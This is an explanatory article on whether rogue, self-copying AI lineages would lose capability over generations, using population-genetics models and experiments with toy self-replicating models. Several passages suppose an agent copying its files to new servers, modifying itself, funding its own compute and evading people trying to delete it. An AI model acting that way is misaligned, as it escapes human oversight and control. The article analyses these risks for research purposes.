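# Error accumulation and capability decay in self-modifying AI lineages

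## What is the argument that self-modifying AI lineages would decay?

A self-modifying AI lineage is an AI system and all the copies, modified or not, that descend from it. According to the decay argument, a small group of AI systems altering themselves, with nobody outside to test the results, would lose abilities faster than it gained them. Small populations of organisms that reproduce asexually can decline in a similar way, accumulating harmful mutations until they die out. People who write about self-modifying lineages mostly expect the opposite, recursive self-improvement, in which a system good enough to redesign itself would produce a better designer, which would then do the same.

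Suppose an agent (a language model that runs in a loop, with tools for acting on a computer) copies its files from a rented server to a second machine and starts itself there. The copy then trains its model a little further on records of its own past work, rewrites the code that plans long jobs, and deletes a tool it has not used lately. Some weeks later it copies its files to a third machine, where the newest copy makes changes of its own. If the rewritten planning code has a fault that shows up only on jobs longer than a day, and nobody runs such a job as a test, the third copy will have the fault too. So will every copy after it, unless a later change happens to repair it.

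### What passes from one copy to the next

A language model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training sets and that determine how the model responds. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, call the software around the weights the harness. It includes the model's standing instructions, tool definitions, stored memories and skills, and the code that connects them. An agent can edit all of this, but not every edit lasts. In the survey's ordering, a revised answer disappears with the task, an adjustment the system makes to its weights while working lasts for a session, and changes to the harness accumulate indefinitely. Only changes that reach the next copy matter for a lineage. These are heritable changes, whether they are in weights, code, tools or memory, and each round of copying or modification whose result is passed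 on is one generation.

Copying an AI does no damage by itself, because a computer can compare a checksum (a short number computed from the whole file) for the copy and the original, and copy again if the two differ. Organisms copy less reliably, and their descendants inherit the errors, just as a mistake in a handwritten recipe passes to everyone who copies from that card. Damage therefore enters an AI lineage only through modification, though some modifications look a lot like copying. For example, an agent that compresses its weights to fit a smaller graphics card rounds off billions of numbers, and its descendants inherit the rounding.

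In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) asks whether language models could count as alive and, to help answer this, distinguishes five ways one could reproduce.

| Way of reproducing | What the child inherits | Where change enters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the weight file | the weights, exactly | nowhere | copies itself, cannot evolve |
| Train a new model from a short program that the parent writes out | the text of the program | errors in writing it out | selection improves the copying; content outside selection drifts |
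| Copy the weights and mutate them | the weights | random changes during copying | dies out, freezes, or adapts a little and stalls |
| Train the child on text that the parent generates | the program and part of the parent's knowledge | errors in generating the text | program survives almost intact, knowledge only in part |
| Copy the weights and train the copy further | the weights and a collection of training text | changes to that text | unknown: Hintze did not test it |

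The agent on the rented server comes closest to the bottom row, which makes the question hard to settle with existing experiments.

### Selection and drift

A system's replication success, which biologists call fitness, is the expected number of working descendants it leaves. A system can copy itself quickly and still leave no working descendants. In one of Hintze's runs, small models competed on copying speed alone, and a mutant that barely trained its offspring took 99 of the 100 parent slots in a single generation. Its offspring could not copy themselves, and the population died out in the next generation.

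Selection occurs when heritable differences lead some versions to leave more working descendants than others. This requires a population that varies. Ten thousand servers running the same file all have the same version, so selection cannot favor one over another. The population size that matters for selection is therefore the number of systems that vary independently.

Genetic drift is change in a population by chance. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, illustrates it with rare surnames, which vanish from small villages although nothing selects against them. In the standard model, each generation is a random sample of *n* from the previous one, and the chance that two randomly chosen members differ shrinks on average by a factor of (1 − 1/*n*) every generation. After 50 generations, a village of 20 households would keep about 8% of its original variety,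 and a town of 1,000 households about 95%. Chance can also eliminate the best version in a population. If only two of twenty agents still have a sound planner, the population could lose it because both of their machines go offline in the same week for reasons unrelated to planning.

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, starts from a standard result of population genetics, the Price equation, which puts the contest between selection and harmful change in one line:

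change in mean fitness = Var(*f*) / *f̄* + average of (*f′* − *f*)

Here *f* is the fitness of one system, *f̄* is the population's mean fitness, Var(*f*) is the variance (spread) of fitness, and *f′* is the expected fitness of that system's offspring. The average weights each parent by the number of offspring it leaves. The variance term is the effect of selection and is never negative. The other term is the effect of modification. Mean fitness falls when modification lowers it by more than selection raises it.

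Suppose half the systems have fitness 1.1 and the other half 0.9. The mean is 1 and the variance 0.01, so selection raises mean fitness by 0.01 per generation, and modifications that lower offspring fitness by 0.01 on average cancel that gain exactly. If all the systems are identical, the variance is zero, so selection adds nothing and the next generation's mean fitness falls by the full average loss. Harris's equation tracks proportions and omits chance, so in a small population drift also affects the outcome.

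### The argument step by step

The argument concerns a rogue AI population, meaning AI systems that run and copy themselves outside any human's control. It goes like this:

1. Each generation changes what it passes on.
2. Most unguided changes that have any effect do harm.
3. The population is small, in that few systems vary separately.
4. No outside check removes the damaged versions.
5. So harmful changes accumulate faster than selection removes them, and capability (what the systems can do, measured by their success on tasks) falls over the generations.

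The conclusion does not strictly follow from the four premises. Whether a lineage decays depends on how often harmful changes arise, how much harm each one does and how strongly selection acts, and the premises specify none of these. Some of the premises are also much less secure than others.

The claim that most unguided changes do harm is well supported. Harris treats this as normal in biology, and changes probably break computer code more easily than DNA. Hintze studied a model that reproduces by writing out a 1,791-character program, which a computer then uses to train the next model. Of 60 offspring over three generations, 43 were exact copies. The other 17 all had errors in the program, and none of them could reproduce.

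In an experiment by Hintze, tiny language models that copied their own weights became less able to copy themselves as random changes accumulated. Each population had 100 models with 10,761 weights each, and every model altered a few weights at random when it copied itself (about one weight per copy at the highest of four mutation rates). Each model also carried instructions for a simple block-catching game. Selection was strong, as each additional trial a model got right, out of 80, raised its expected number of offspring by a fifth. Hintze started 100 populations at each mutation rate and followed them for up to 5,000 generations. Average scores rose from 50% to between 57% and 60% and then stopped improving, while the share of models still able to copy themselves fell, fastest at the highest mutation rate, where most populations died out. Hintze attributes the decline to the copying code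 taking up 1,430 of the 2,030 characters that each model wrote out, so a random change that altered the text at all usually hit that code.

The same experiment gives the best reason to doubt that every generation must change what it passes on. Twelve populations at the highest rate neither died out nor improved. Each had independently altered two characters in its code, which turned the line that mutated the weights into a comment. Computers skip comments, so from then on the copies were exact. Hintze then tried to prevent this by giving every child identical to its parent a fitness of zero, and all 80 populations in that run died out. So a lineage can stop its own decay by no longer changing, but then it also stops adapting.

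The argument is most open to dispute where it calls the changes "unguided". An agent that rewrites its planning code is trying to improve it, whereas mutation has no goal. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, makes this point in its release on a paper that warns of "evolvable AI". It says such systems could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for beneficial random changes. Harris also drops random mutation and models self-design as a walk along a branching tree of possible programs, in which each program designs its successors and the walk never returns to an earlier program.

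Harris shows that fitness need not rise in such a model. In the simplest tree, each program designs exactly one successor, and fitness along that chain can sink towards zero. Fitness does converge to the highest value the lineage can reach if two further assumptions hold: fitness has an upper limit, and every system has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of descendants identical to itself. Exact copying is a large part of the reason, because it preserves good versions while new designs are tried.

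An agent's intention to improve itself helps only to the extent that it can tell whether its changes worked. Chen and colleagues report that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that naive attempts can make the answers worse. An agent can, however, run code against tests without any human present. So "unguided" should probably cover changes that an agent intends as improvements but cannot reliably check, and how many of its changes this includes will depend on what it is changing.

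Small populations do not always decay, either. In another of Hintze's experiments, 100 models competed for a fixed computing budget, starting from a deliberately poor copier that reproduced itself exactly only 5.5% of the time. In generations 1 to 3, only 7 to 12 of the 100 could reproduce. By generation 16, the rate of exact copying had reached 92% because two mutations had spread through the whole population. Both were deletions that knocked out two settings at once, so losing settings can sometimes help. However, this population's survival depended directly on copying accuracy.

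The argument assumes that no outside check removes damaged versions, but replication itself removes some, since a version that fails to copy itself has no descendants. Replication tests only the abilities it needs, however. Hintze followed a single lineage whose program carried 100 facts, and selected it only for accurate and efficient copying. After 300 steps, 26 of the fact lines had mutated and the model answered 84 of the 100 questions correctly, down from all of them. The argument is therefore strongest for abilities that a lineage can lose without leaving fewer descendants. The premise is weaker for a rogue agent that has to earn money for its servers and avoid the people trying to delete it, because those tasks would test far more of its abilities than copying tests in a toy replicator.

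### Who has come near it

The argument combines ideas from population genetics and machine learning, and no published work seems to state the whole of it for rogue AI.

The biological part of the argument is old. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics*, a review, describes how a small asexual population can lose its fittest type by chance, cannot restore it, and eventually shrinks because too few offspring survive. *Biological evolution through mutation, selection, and drift* identifies what each kind of decay requires. Mutation and selection are enough for an error threshold, an error rate above which selection can no longer maintain the fittest type. Muller's ratchet, the stepwise loss of the least damaged members, also requires random drift, and the final meltdown requires a population whose size can change.

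Among work on AI, Hintze's comes closest to this argument, with toy populations that did melt down, but it concludes that the evolution of capable models would limit itself because they can copy themselves perfectly. In Harris's model, fitness can fall to zero, but humans decide which systems get computing power, so it does not describe a rogue population. Gilestro treats successive generations of models as a population and compares Muller's ratchet to model collapse, the loss of rare content when models train on model output. Gilestro's model covers retraining under an operator's control and omits the ratchet's mutational mechanism. The forum post *The singularity has an eigen limit* applies the error threshold to self-improvement without outside signals, but it is a weak source because it is an untested conjecture and the forum's filter rejected it as machine-written.

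### Two claims that resemble it

Decay requires heritable change, so the decay argument does not apply if AI would not evolve at all. A lineage of exact copies would neither improve nor decay. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Boudry takes a milder position than denying that AI would evolve. He argues that people still breed today's AI systems, as they breed dogs, and that blind natural selection would begin only if some systems escaped that control, which he thinks plausible in the long run. Because his claim is about who does the selecting, it leaves open whether escaped systems would get better or worse.

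A lineage that decays can still be dangerous. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, consider evolving AI a potentially catastrophic threat. Boudry disputes how near that threat is but still endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents in *What Does AI Want?*. A lineage may do considerable damage before it declines, or it may lose most of its abilities and spread more easily as a result. One of Hintze's lineages, selected for accurate and efficient copying, reduced the resources needed for each copy more than 20,000-fold. In the process it lost its attention layer, the component that lets a language model relate one part of a text to another, but it kept copying itself. Hintze thinks a small replicator selected to exploit a security weakness is already feasible.

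## How do small populations lose their fittest members?

Small populations lose their fittest members by chance, and those that reproduce asexually cannot get them back. The geneticist Hermann Muller described this process in 1964. Joseph Felsenstein named it Muller's ratchet in 1974, after the toothed wheel that turns only one way, and John Haigh worked out the basic mathematics in 1978. The argument that small AI lineages would decay rests mostly on this mechanism.

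### How the ratchet turns

Haigh's model has three parameters: the population size *N*, the average number *U* of new harmful changes that each offspring acquires, and the selection coefficient *s*, which is the fraction by which one harmful change lowers replication success. Because *s* is the same for every change, a member with *k* harmful changes has fitness (1 − *s*)^*k*. If *s* is 0.05, a member with three harmful changes leaves about 86% as many offspring as a member with none.

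In a very large population, selection and new changes soon balance. Suppose that the number of harmful changes per member has a Poisson distribution (the pattern that rare, independent events produce, such as typing errors per page) with mean *m*. Heinzel, Pfaffelhuber and Wakolbinger (2026), in *A small noise approximation for Muller's Ratchet*, show what one generation does to it. Selection thins out the more damaged members, which lowers the mean to *m*(1 − *s*), and new changes then raise it by *U*. The mean stays put when *m*(1 − *s*) + *U* = *m*, which gives *m* = *U*/*s*. In a Poisson distribution with that mean, a fraction e^(−*U*/*s*) of the members have no harmful changes, so the undamaged class holds on average

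*n₀* = *N* · e^(−*U*/*s*)

members.

Suppose a population has 1,000 members and each offspring acquires an average of 0.5 new harmful changes (*U* = 0.5). If each change reduces fitness by 20%, the average member carries 2.5 of them and about 82 members carry none. If each change reduces fitness by 5%, the average member carries 10 and the expected number of members with none, *n₀*, is about 0.05, so the population would usually have no undamaged members. It would need about 22,000 members to have one on average.

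Average fitness does not show when a population has few or no undamaged members left. *Muller's ratchet with overlapping generations* (Metzger and Eule, 2013) gives the mean fitness at balance as e^(−*U*), whatever the value of *s*. When *U* is 0.5, mean fitness is 61% of an undamaged member's, whether the population has 82 undamaged members or none.

At balance, an undamaged member leaves one undamaged offspring on average, but about a third leave none and others leave two or three. The size of the undamaged class therefore varies by chance from generation to generation. If it reaches zero, the ratchet clicks, and members with one harmful change become the best in the population. Selection depends only on relative fitness, so this new best class is as vulnerable to chance loss as the old one was. Each click multiplies the fitness of the best remaining members by (1 − *s*).

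The lost class cannot return because offspring inherit all of their parent's harmful changes. A new change could in principle undo an old one, but it would have to hit the same place and restore exactly what was there, which is so unlikely in a long genome that the model omits it. Sex would solve the problem. Once the class is lost, every member carries at least one harmful change, but not necessarily the same one, so two parents with harmful changes in different places can have a child with none. Restoring a stored ancestor would also work, but organisms don't keep stored copies of their ancestors.

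### Fast and slow ratchets

According to Metzger and Eule, Jain showed in 2008 that the rate at which the ratchet clicks must depend on the product of *n₀* (the number of undamaged members) and *s*, not on *n₀* alone.

The product *n₀*·*s* is the ratio of two times. Chance takes roughly *n₀* generations to change the size of the undamaged class by an amount as large as the class itself. When undamaged members are unusually rare, the average competitor is worse, so the remaining undamaged members do better and selection returns the class to its usual size in roughly 1/*s* generations. A class of 100 is fairly safe if each harmful change lowers fitness by 10%, since the product is then 10. If each change lowers fitness by 0.1%, the product is 0.1 and selection is much too slow to prevent the loss of the class.

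For the population of 1,000 with *U* at 0.5, the numbers come out like this:

| Harm per change (*s*) | Average changes per member (*U*/*s*) | Undamaged members (*n₀*) | *n₀*·*s* | Ratchet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.002 | fast |
| 0.1 | 5 | 7 | 0.7 | fast |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 82 | 16 | slow |
| 0.5 | 1 | 368 | 184 | almost still |

When *n₀*·*s* is small, clicks follow one another quickly and the population moves towards more damage like a travelling wave. When it is much larger than 1, the population settles down after each click, and the next click requires a rare, large fluctuation. In this regime, the click rate falls exponentially as *n₀*·*s* grows.

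A population can quickly lose even a seemingly large class of undamaged members. Heinzel and colleagues simulated 1,000 populations of 10,000 members each, with *U* = 0.04 and *s* = 0.01. The formula gives each population about 183 undamaged members at balance and a product of 1.8. By generation 2,000, the ratchet had clicked at least once in 942 of the populations.

No exact formula for the click rate exists, and Heinzel and colleagues think that one "seems out of reach". Some common approximations are off by as much as a factor of two. This error hardly matters for the decay argument, because the exponential in *n₀* produces much larger differences. In the population with 82 undamaged members, doubling *U* to 1 would leave only 7, and the population would have to grow twelvefold to get back to 82. So the harm and frequency of changes usually matter more than the number of systems, but nobody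 has good figures for either in AI lineages.

### Which changes do the most damage

A population loses its fittest members more often when harmful changes are mild, but each loss then does less damage. Gabriel, Lynch and Bürger (1993), in *Muller's Ratchet and Mutational Meltdowns*, simulated populations until they died out and found that changes of intermediate harm killed them soonest. In populations with room for eight members and one new harmful change per hundred offspring, the average time to extinction was 5,609 generations when each change lowered the chance of survival by 1%, 1,295 at 10%, 2,598 at 28% and 20,804 at 46%.

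Mildly harmful changes are the most dangerous because they can stay in the population until every member carries at least one. Harmless changes do no damage, and lethal ones disappear with their first carrier. The most dangerous value of *s*, the harm each change does, is smaller in larger populations. For large populations in which parents always produce enough offspring to fill the available room, Gabriel and colleagues approximate it as *U*/(*x* + *U*), where *x* solves *Nx* = e^*x* − 1. With 500 members and *U* at 0.5, that is about 0.06.

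Repair can shorten the life of a lineage. Gabriel and colleagues simulated two populations that exchanged migrants, one in which every harmful change was lethal and one in which each change did only limited harm. When the limited harm was very small, the milder type usually took over. Above a certain level of harm, the population in which every change was lethal was more likely to win, and the range of harm over which it had the advantage widened as the populations got larger. Poor repair that turns a fatal fault into a moderate one therefore helps the individual but may drive its lineage extinct. An AI agent would be doing something similar if it patched a crash in a way that made its planner wrong one time in twenty. The crash would have ended that copy's line, whereas the unreliable planner is passed on to the next copy.

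### Changes too small for selection

In a small population, luck easily outweighs a small difference in the average number of offspring. The rule of thumb in population genetics is that selection decides the fate of a change only if *N*·*s* is greater than 1, where *N* is the population size and *s* is the fractional difference the change makes to the average number of offspring. Changes with a smaller effect behave as though they were neutral. Among 20 systems, this includes any change that reduces the average number of offspring by less than about 5%. Among 1,000, the threshold is about 0.1%.

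Neutral changes accumulate at a rate that does not depend on population size. If no member has an advantage, each of the *N* members is equally likely to be the one whose descendants eventually make up the whole population, so a new neutral change has a 1/*N* chance of spreading to everyone. If each member acquires *U* such changes per generation, the population produces *N*·*U*, of which *U* become permanent. Suppose each of 20 systems acquires one change every ten generations, and each change lowers fitness by 1%. After 100 generations, the systems would share about eight to ten of these changes and would have lost 8 to 10% of their fitness, and selection would do almost nothing to prevent it.

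Selection among replicators cannot preserve abilities that have no effect on replication, whatever the population size. Gabriel and colleagues modeled this in mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. Mitochondria have their own small genome and usually pass from mother to child without recombination. Most of their genes serve the cell and are not directly involved in making new mitochondria, so a harmful change in one of them may weaken the cell without putting the mitochondrion at a disadvantage against other mitochondria. In the researchers' model, with one to ten harmful changes per thousand host-cell generations, a line of mitochondria dies out with its host within a few hundred to several thousand generations. Gabriel and colleagues thought this decay very difficult, "maybe impossible", for a single line to avoid. Only competition between hosts could remove the damaged lines.

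Selection does not preserve skills that an AI lineage doesn't use to survive or copy itself, just as it did not preserve the facts that Hintze's copying lineage forgot. Losing unneeded genes can even be an advantage in the short run. Mitochondria with large deletions sometimes replicate faster, possibly because they have less DNA to copy, and they can then crowd out the working ones.

### Mutational meltdown

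In Haigh's model the population stays the same size even as all its members get worse. Lynch and Gabriel dropped this assumption in 1990, and they developed the result with Bürger and others over the following years.

As long as parents produce more viable offspring than the environment has room for, the population stays full despite the damage. Once the average parent leaves fewer than one surviving offspring, the population shrinks. A smaller population has fewer undamaged members, so the ratchet speeds up. The threshold of 1/*N* also rises, so selection misses changes it would have removed in a larger population. Fitness falls further, and the population shrinks again. Lynch and Gabriel named this spiral mutational meltdown.

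Suppose the average parent starts with ten surviving offspring, and each click reduces that number by 5%. The population would stay at full size through 44 clicks and begin to shrink at the 45th, so counting its members would not reveal the problem for most of the decline. An AI system that can copy itself easily might have a much larger surplus than ten, which would delay the shrinking without slowing the clicks that precede it.

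In the version of the model most favorable to survival, parents always refill the population, and it dies out only if every offspring dies in the same generation. With room for 512 members, *U* at 0.5 and *s* at 0.01, these populations lasted about 1,300 generations on average. When Gabriel and colleagues let populations grow by at most 65% per generation, the average fell to 175. In the more favorable version, raising the number of members 64-fold, from 8 to 512, lengthened survival less than sevenfold. Gabriel and colleagues concluded that an asexual lineage of moderate size is unlikely to last more than a few thousand generations, and expected natural populations to die out far sooner than most of their simulated ones.

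### Bottleneck experiments

Biologists have tested the idea by repeatedly reducing populations to one individual. With viruses, they use plaques, the clear spots that form where a virus has killed a patch of host cells. The experimenter picks one plaque, spreads its viruses over fresh cells, then picks one of the new plaques and repeats the process. According to Novella (2016), the virus goes through about six generations in each round, or passage. Selection among lines is weak because each passage starts from a single plaque. Some selection remains because the experimenter can't pick variants that grow too poorly to form a visible plaque.

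Chao reported the best-known result in 1990. He passed many replicate lines of φ6, a virus that infects bacteria, through single plaques, and their fitness fell overall, as Novella recounts. Duarte, Clarke and colleagues, in *Rapid fitness losses in mammalian RNA virus clones due to Muller's ratchet*, found the same in vesicular stomatitis virus, which infects animals and does not recombine. Clarke, Duarte and colleagues (1993), in *Genetic bottlenecks and population passages cause profound fitness differences in RNA viruses*, then repeated the passages at 37 °C instead of 32 °C. The losses persisted, so they were not merely due to mutants that grow well only at the lower temperature. Neutral and harmful mutations also dominated in a virus that infects fungi, according to *The Signatures of Natural Selection and Molecular Evolution in Fusarium graminearum Virus*.

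These viruses store their genes as RNA and mutate exceptionally fast, which favors the ratchet. Andersson and Hughes (1996), in *Muller's ratchet decreases fitness of a DNA-based microbe*, therefore tested the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*, whose mutation rate is more typical, and reported that the ratchet lowers its fitness too. *Salmonella* lineages that could not obtain genes from other bacteria also lost particular abilities. *The Evolutionary Maintenance of Amino Acid Prototrophy in Escherichia coli* lists the ability to make certain amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, among those lost.

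How much fitness a line loses depends on its environment. In *Genome instability footprint under rapamycin and hydroxyurea treatments*, yeast lines went through 60 single-cell bottlenecks while exposed to one of two drugs. Under hydroxyurea, the doubling time rose from 2.06 to 2.42 hours, with about half of the increase in the first 15 bottlenecks. Under rapamycin, it did not change significantly. When the same lines evolved in large populations instead, clones with doubling times of 1.91 and 1.48 hours appeared after about 50 generations.

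Such experiments may not demonstrate Muller's ratchet. *Biological evolution through mutation, selection, and drift* reports a remark by the geneticist Brian Charlesworth that a bottleneck of one individual shows only that harmful mutations occur. When *N* is 1, there is no fittest class to lose by chance, and every mutation gets through unless it kills its carrier or hides it from the experimenter. This is a good reason to doubt the experiments as tests of Haigh's model. It is a weaker reason to think larger populations are safe, because fitness also fell in virus experiments with milder bottlenecks. An AI agent that always continues from its newest version and deletes the previous one goes through a bottleneck of one at every step, as the plaque lines did, so the extreme experiments are arguably the relevant ones for that kind of lineage.

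### Digital organisms in small populations

Experiments with software allow far more generations and complete control over mutation. LaBar and Adami (2017), in *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations*, used Avida, a system in which short computer programs copy themselves, mutate at random and compete for processor time. Programs that copy themselves faster leave more offspring, and each offspring replaces a random member of a full population, so both selection and drift act on the population. They ran 100 populations of 100 programs and 100 populations of 10,000 programs for 100,000 generations.

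Fitness rose even in the small populations, where the most common program in each reached a median of 1.85 times the ancestor's fitness, compared with 2.05 times in the large populations. LaBar and Adami then made all 1,250 possible single mutations in each of these programs. Mildly harmful mutations, which reduce fitness by less than 5%, made up 11% of the mutations in programs from small populations and 31% in programs from large ones.

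This difference protected the programs that had evolved in small populations. LaBar and Adami put each program into ten new populations of 50 members for 1,000 generations. Programs from small populations lost a median of 1% of their fitness, while those from large populations lost 6%. They call this resistance drift robustness. When they compared programs of equal fitness, the ones from small populations still had fewer mildly harmful mutations, so the lower fitness of the small populations does not explain the result.

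The explanation they give is that small populations can only keep what they can defend. Imagine two designs, a slightly better one that many small improvements build up, and a slightly worse one that depends on a single large improvement. A small population keeps losing the small improvements to drift, so it ends up with the sturdier design. LaBar and Adami calculate the population size below which this happens:

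*N* = 1 + (*n* − 1) · ln(1/*κ*) / (2*ε*)

Here *n* is the number of small steps to the better design, *ε* is its fitness advantage over the sturdy one, and *κ* is the rate of beneficial mutations divided by their average benefit. With *κ* at 0.01 and *ε* at 1%, the switch happens at about 230 members if the better design takes two steps, and at about 2,070 if it takes ten.

To check that harmful mutations were responsible, they evolved another 100 small populations in which such mutations could not occur. These reached a median fitness of 2.05, the same as the large populations, and lost 5% in the later test with 50 members. Drift therefore reduced the small populations' fitness by roughly a tenth of what they could otherwise have reached, but the loss did not keep growing. This is perhaps the best evidence against the simplest version of the decay argument, in which small populations must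 keep losing fitness. However, the result depends on a sturdier design existing and the population being able to reach it, and it comes from Avida, where selection acted on copying speed in every generation.

### Why some small populations persist

The ratchet model assumes that beneficial mutations never happen, but in at least some species they are less rare than experiments on most organisms suggested. *Frequent Beneficial Mutations during Single-Colony Serial Transfer* reports that *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes pneumonia, often acquired them even when experimenters transferred single colonies. It also lists organisms whose lines had lost fitness under relaxed selection, including fruit flies, nematode worms, yeast and a small flowering plant.

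Compensating changes, which offset earlier damage without undoing it, become more common as the damage grows, because a damaged organism has more to put right than a perfectly adapted one, in which almost any change is harmful. Some models therefore predict that a population loses fitness only until harmful and compensating changes balance, then stays at that level. A population that starts below that level gains fitness towards it, as *Biological evolution through mutation, selection, and drift* describes. Nematode worms may offer a natural example. Howe and Denver (2008), in *Muller's Ratchet and compensatory mutation in Caenorhabditis briggsae mitochondrial genome evolution*, found harmful deletions in the mitochondria of wild worms, and worms with a larger share of them had fewer offspring. They also found mutations that probably keep the share of damaged mitochondria down.

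The ratchet can also stop without any beneficial mutations. In *Finite genome size can halt Muller's ratchet*, Schoenmeyr and Wilke point out that each click leaves fewer sites where another mutation could do considerable damage, while the total number of mutations per generation stays the same. In their model, this alone can halt the ratchet in a small population. By then, however, the population has already lost many of its abilities.

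Observed lifespans fit the ratchet only loosely. Clonal lineages of animals and plants arise often and typically last 10,000 to 100,000 generations. That is short in evolutionary terms, which supports the theory, but at least several times longer than Gabriel and colleagues expected for lineages of moderate size. The lineages may have been larger, or compensation may have helped. A few are very old, such as the bdelloid rotifers, microscopic animals that survive harsh conditions. One suggestion is that these conditions have helped them last by making every defect harmful enough for selection to remove.

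*Escherichia coli* gives some support to that idea. It needs 59 genes to make its amino acids, and each gene breaks at a rate of one in ten million to one in a million per generation, yet most wild strains can still make all the amino acids they need. *Shigella*, a close relative that lives only in humans, has usually lost part of this ability, and such losses are common in bacteria whose surroundings supply amino acids. Selection apparently preserves an ability when the organism has to use it.

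Bacteria also take up genes from one another, which can replace a broken gene with a working one. In the model of *Horizontal Gene Transfer Can Rescue Prokaryotes from Muller's Ratchet*, this stops harmful mutations from accumulating if it happens often enough, and smaller populations need it to happen more often. The genes come mostly from dead cells and are on average slightly worse than those of living cells, so transfer harms the average recipient and helps only by occasionally restoring an undamaged genome.

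## When does copying error outrun selection?

The ratchet works through chance losses, so a large enough population can delay it for a very long time. Copying errors can also eliminate the best version from a population of any size, if they arise faster than selection removes them. The chemist Manfred Eigen (1971), in *Selforganization of Matter and the Evolution of Biological Macromolecules*, worked out when this happens. He wanted to know how the first self-copying molecules could have kept any information, since they had no enzymes to correct copying errors.

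### Eigen's error threshold

Treat a molecule as a sequence of *L* symbols, and suppose that each symbol has a probability *μ* of coming out wrong in a copy. The whole copy is then perfect with probability

*Q* = (1 − *μ*)^*L*

which is close to e^(−*μL*) when errors are rare. The product *μL* is the average number of errors per copy. At one error per copy, about 37% of copies are perfect.

Suppose that the best sequence leaves *σ* copies for every copy that an average competitor leaves. Only a fraction *Q* of its copies are perfect, while the competitors' copies are practically all competitors, because a random error almost never restores the best sequence exactly. The best sequence therefore survives only if

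*σQ* > 1, which means that *L* can be at most about ln *σ* / *μ*.

With *μ* at 0.001 and *σ* at 10, the limit is about 2,300 symbols. A population cannot keep a longer sequence, even if it copies itself ten times as fast as its competitors. Biologists call this limit the error threshold.

The loss is gradual up to the threshold. If all sequences break down equally fast, Eigen's equations give the best sequence a share of (*σQ* − 1)/(*σ* − 1) of the population once selection and error balance:

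| Length (*L*) | Perfect copies (*Q*) | *σQ* | Best sequence's share of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 61% | 6.1 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 3.7 | 30% |
| 2,000 | 14% | 1.4 | 4% |
| 2,300 | 10% | 1.001 | 0.02% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 0.5 | none |

At 2,000 symbols the best sequence is still safe, but 96% of the population consists of its damaged relatives.

The limit grows only with the logarithm of *σ*, so a larger advantage helps little. Raising *σ* from 10 to 100 doubles the limit to about 4,600 symbols, as does halving the error rate. Eigen concluded that copying has to become more accurate as sequences get longer. This leads to Eigen's paradox, in which a molecule needs error-correcting enzymes to grow long, but only a long molecule can encode them.

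Eigen's result holds for an infinite population, where chance plays no part, so even a very large population loses its best sequence beyond the threshold. A finite population can also lose its best sequence below the threshold, through Muller's ratchet, as Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005) point out in *Quasispecies Made Simple*. The loss is much faster beyond the threshold, because selection then favors the sequence's competitors.

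### When the population itself dies out

The error threshold is a comparison between types, and a population can keep growing after crossing it. Bull and his co-authors show this with two types. Type A leaves three offspring and type B leaves two, but A is more fragile. Errors spoil a fraction *m* of B's offspring and 2*m* of A's. A's spoiled offspring become type B, and B's spoiled offspring die. So each A leaves 3(1 − 2*m*) offspring of its own type, and each B leaves 2(1 − *m*).

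The two numbers are equal, at 1.5, when *m* is 0.25. Above this error threshold, B displaces A, but the population still grows, and it dies out only when *m* passes 0.5. If both types left half as many offspring, the error threshold would stay at 0.25, because it depends only on the ratio of their offspring numbers. But A could no longer replace itself once *m* passed about 0.17, and B could not replace itself at any error rate, so the population would die out before *m* reached the error threshold.

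Extinction therefore needs its own condition. Bull, Sanjuán and Wilke (2007), in *Theory of Lethal Mutagenesis for Viruses*, derived one for lethal mutagenesis, the attempt to kill a virus by raising its mutation rate with a drug. Let *R* be the number of offspring that an undamaged member leaves when no harmful changes occur, and *U* the average number of new harmful changes per offspring. A fraction e^(−*U*) of the offspring have no new harmful change, so the undamaged class shrinks, and the whole population with it, when

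*R* · e^(−*U*) < 1

If the undamaged members cannot replace themselves, neither can the damaged ones, which leave fewer offspring. The condition does not depend on how much harm each change does, just as the mean fitness at balance did not. A population with *R* = 10 can tolerate up to 2.3 harmful changes per offspring, and one with *R* = 2 only about 0.7.

For a virus, *R* is the number of offspring that infect new cells, so it depends on the virus's surroundings as well as its genes. A drug or an immune response that halves *R* lowers the tolerable *U* by 0.7, even if it causes no mutations.

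Like Eigen's, this condition leaves out chance. *Two sides of the same coin*, a 2017 article on the extinction of RNA viruses, contrasts such models with models of mutational meltdown, in which the outcome depends on population size. Wylie and Shakhnovich (2012) studied both factors together in *Mutation Induced Extinction in Finite Populations* and note that a small population can die out sooner. The condition is therefore best read as a limit that no population can exceed for long, though small populations may fail well before reaching it.

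### What mutagens did to viruses

Some of these drugs resemble the building blocks of RNA, so the virus builds them into its genome, where they cause errors in the next round of copying. *Does Mutational Robustness Inhibit Extinction by Lethal Mutagenesis in Viral Populations?* (O'Dea, Keller and Wilke, 2010) lists several viruses that mutagens have reduced or wiped out, including poliovirus, HIV-1 and foot-and-mouth virus.

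These results don't prove Eigen's threshold, though virologists have often taken them as proof. virology.ws' *Pushing viruses over the error threshold*, for instance, concludes from them that RNA viruses live close to it. But Eigen's theory doesn't predict extinction. Crossing the threshold replaces one type with another, while extinction depends on how many offspring survive. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection* makes the same objection, and in 2005 Bull, Meyers and Lachmann knew of no experiment that had demonstrated an error threshold.

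The evidence for the extinction condition is better but still limited. High doses of mutagen kill virus populations in the laboratory, but *Empirical Complexities in the Genetic Foundations of Lethal Mutagenesis* (Bull, Joyce and colleagues, 2013) reports that only one study had tested the genetic theory behind this. Mutagens can also kill viruses in other ways. *Lethal mutagenesis of an RNA plant virus via lethal defection* attributes one extinction to defective genomes that interfered with the working ones.

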